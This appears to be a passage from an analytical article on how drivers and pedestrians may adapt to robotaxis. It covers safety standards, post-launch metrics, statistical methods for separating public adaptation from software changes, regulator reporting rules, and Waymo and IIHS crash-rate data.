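ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because software misinterprets what the sensors detect. It also covers foreseeable misuse, or using the system in a way its maker did not intend but could have predicted. A rider who opens a door into a bike lane fits that description. A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi isn't using it, so engineers would more naturally treat that driver as part of the traffic the car has to handle. In both cases, the analysis covers adaptation only if somebody predicts it.

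IEEE 2846 identifies which behaviors of other road users a safety model should make assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but it does not set the values. Hasuo notes that RSS was promoted in the work that led to this standard. Stating the assumptions openly lets someone check later whether they still hold. But a company could comply using values taken from human traffic, and it would not learn from the standard when drivers had stopped behaving that way.

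In a proposal led from the University of Michigan, Liu and colleagues argue that existing standards, including ISO 21448 and the safety-case standard UL 4600, focus too much on the vehicle. They propose that an independent body test how automated cars behave among other road users. The car would first take a kind of driving test in set situations, then drive in simulated traffic to estimate its crash rate.

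The proposal accounts for some human responses. Under it, a car scores lower for excessive caution, because braking earlier or harder than others expect can get it hit from behind. It also covers whether a car avoids trouble, for example by not lingering in another driver's blind spot.

However, the cut-in test doesn't cover learning by other drivers. The merging car holds its speed and doesn't react to the automated car, which makes the test easier to run on a track. Liu and colleagues fit the range of cut-ins to data on human driving, and leave out those so close that no car could avoid a crash. If drivers adapted by making such close cut-ins more often, a car could pass the test just as easily and crash more on the street.

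The simulated drivers are dangerous mainly when they briefly fail to notice a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjust how often this happens until the simulated crashes match real ones. But these lapses don't represent a driver who sees a robotaxi and pulls out because he expects it to brake. To include such drivers, the researchers would need data from streets where people have had time to learn how robotaxis behave.

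### What to measure after launch

An operator can check whether its assumptions still hold by measuring them, but each measure can also change for reasons unrelated to adaptation.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap and speed difference at each cut-in | Drivers leaving robotaxis less room | Congestion, or a longer following distance |
| Forced stops per 1,000 miles | People pulling or stepping out because the car yields | New routes, or software that brakes earlier |
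| Deliberate interference per 1,000 miles | Pranks, protests and attacks | A looser definition of "deliberate" |

Such events are common enough that a change would show up quickly. The 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars came from about 65 hours of recordings, or about 11 an hour. At that rate, a fleet on similar roads would record 1,000 cut-ins in about 93 hours of driving. A fleet of thousands of cars drives that many hours in minutes.

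Serious crashes are far too rare to show quickly whether their rate has changed. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury in 271 million miles. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the rate had doubled, the company would need to compare two periods of about 2.1 billion miles each, or ten years each at 4 million miles a week.

A company should choose the thresholds that trigger a review before launch, when it doesn't know which ones would be inconvenient. Suppose its safety case assumes that 51.8 percent of cut-ins leave a gap under 10 m. If the threshold were 56.5 percent in a sample of 1,000 cut-ins, chance alone would trigger a review only about once in 700 samples. If the true share had risen to 68 percent, almost every sample would trigger one. The company could then rerun its simulations with the new gaps and, if the results were bad, restrict where its cars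 drive until it had fixed the problem.

### Separating the public from the software

Companies launch robotaxis in different cities at different times, which helps researchers distinguish adaptation from changes in driving that would have happened anyway. Suppose that during a city's first year with robotaxis, the share of cut-ins in front of them that are short rises from 60 to 68 percent. In a similar city without robotaxis, the share in front of ordinary cars rises from 50 to 52 percent. If the first city would otherwise have followed the same trend, robotaxis account for about six points of the eight-point rise.

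The comparison works better with several cities where the service opens on different dates. A software update released everywhere on the same day should affect every city at once, whereas people start learning when the service opens in their own city. The method still has weaknesses, because operators don't choose cities at random and videos of robotaxis can influence drivers in cities without them. Researchers should also measure gaps with roadside cameras before the launch, because a test car with visible sensors may already change how people drive.

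Freezing a software version would separate the two causes more directly. Suppose that other people force a fleet's cars to stop 10 times per 1,000 miles at launch. A year later, a few cars still running the original software have 14 forced stops, and cars with the latest version have 9. The total change can be split into two parts:

(14 − 10) + (9 − 14) = −1.

People have become more willing to force a stop, which added four stops, and the new software prevented five. Anyone who saw only the fleet's overall figure would conclude that little had changed.

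About 12,000 miles in each condition would usually be enough to detect a change from 10 to 14 forced stops. The whole fleet drives that far in about half an hour, so the company would need only a few frozen cars. The company shouldn't freeze a version with a known safety defect, though, which limits how long the comparison can run. The frozen cars must also look like the rest of the fleet so that people treat them the same way.

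### What regulators collect

Current reporting rules capture the consequences of adaptation better than adaptation itself. The crash reports that operators send to the federal regulator include even minor bumps. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reported between vehicles or with objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. But the reports don't include a driver who cuts in 5 m ahead of a robotaxi without a collision.

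California's rules come closer, because they require companies to report when cars get stuck in traffic and, for vehicles with a testing permit, when they brake hard. But neither set of rules appears to require companies to report how much space drivers leave when they cut in front of the car, or times when someone forces the car to stop and it then drives on.

Researchers also have trouble using the crash reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, concluded that the federal system can't adequately monitor a large expansion of robotaxis, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). For its study, *Rise of the machines*, the institute had people read and classify the written description of each crash, a method the study calls unsustainable as fleets grow. The researchers could calculate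 crash rates only for Waymo, because mileage figures weren't available for the other companies.

A regulator could require companies to submit a short quarterly table for each city, listing miles driven, software versions, cut-in gaps and forced stops. Their cars already record most of this. If companies object that the figures reveal how their software works, the regulator could collect the details confidentially and publish only the trends.

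### Whether crash rates already include adaptation

A skeptic could reply that none of this matters if robotaxis rarely crash. Waymo's cars drive among people, including those who cut in, step into the road or follow too closely, so the crash rate already reflects whatever these people have learned so far.

The latest figures support this argument. Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its vehicles had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, 82 percent fewer with any injury, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed. These comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so they include those that an adapting driver caused.

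The reduction in injury crashes shows no sign of shrinking over time either. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles and again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). These figures are cumulative, so they could hide a small recent change, but if the human benchmark stayed about the same, the reduction over the last 51 million miles alone must have been roughly 80 to 85 percent.

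Independent research supports this. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human-driven cars over about 50 million driverless miles. Other drivers also hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars. This comparison uses the same areas and years for both groups, so it is better evidence than a count of rear-end collisions among robotaxi crashes. Drivers may still have become less careful when following robotaxis, but not so much that they hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars.

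Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes. The company reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Adaptation could explain part of the difference, but so could a car's lack of control over whoever is behind it, which would limit the advantage even if nobody had adapted.

The results for individual cities don't show a clear effect of people's experience with robotaxis. IIHS found that robotaxis had a crash rate 35 percent lower than human drivers in San Francisco and 76 percent lower in Phoenix, although people in both cities have had years to get used to the vehicles. In Austin, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

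Crash rates are less informative about new cities. Waymo publishes comparisons for only five areas, which don't yet include Denver. Even in Atlanta, Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles by June. Human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over that distance. Waymo had none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of the same result.

The figures were also collected with the current number of robotaxis on the road. Waymo plans to have more than four times as many by the end of 2027, which would give people more chances to learn that robotaxis yield. An excellent crash rate from the first half of 2026 is evidence of how people behaved then, and they may behave differently once they have learned this.

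Some of the harm from adaptation may not appear in these rates. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car, because police data on human drivers have the same limit. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits somebody else, the crash doesn't count. If a pedestrian used to robotaxis steps out in front of a human driver and is hit, the crash would go into the human drivers' record instead, and could make robotaxis look safer by comparison.
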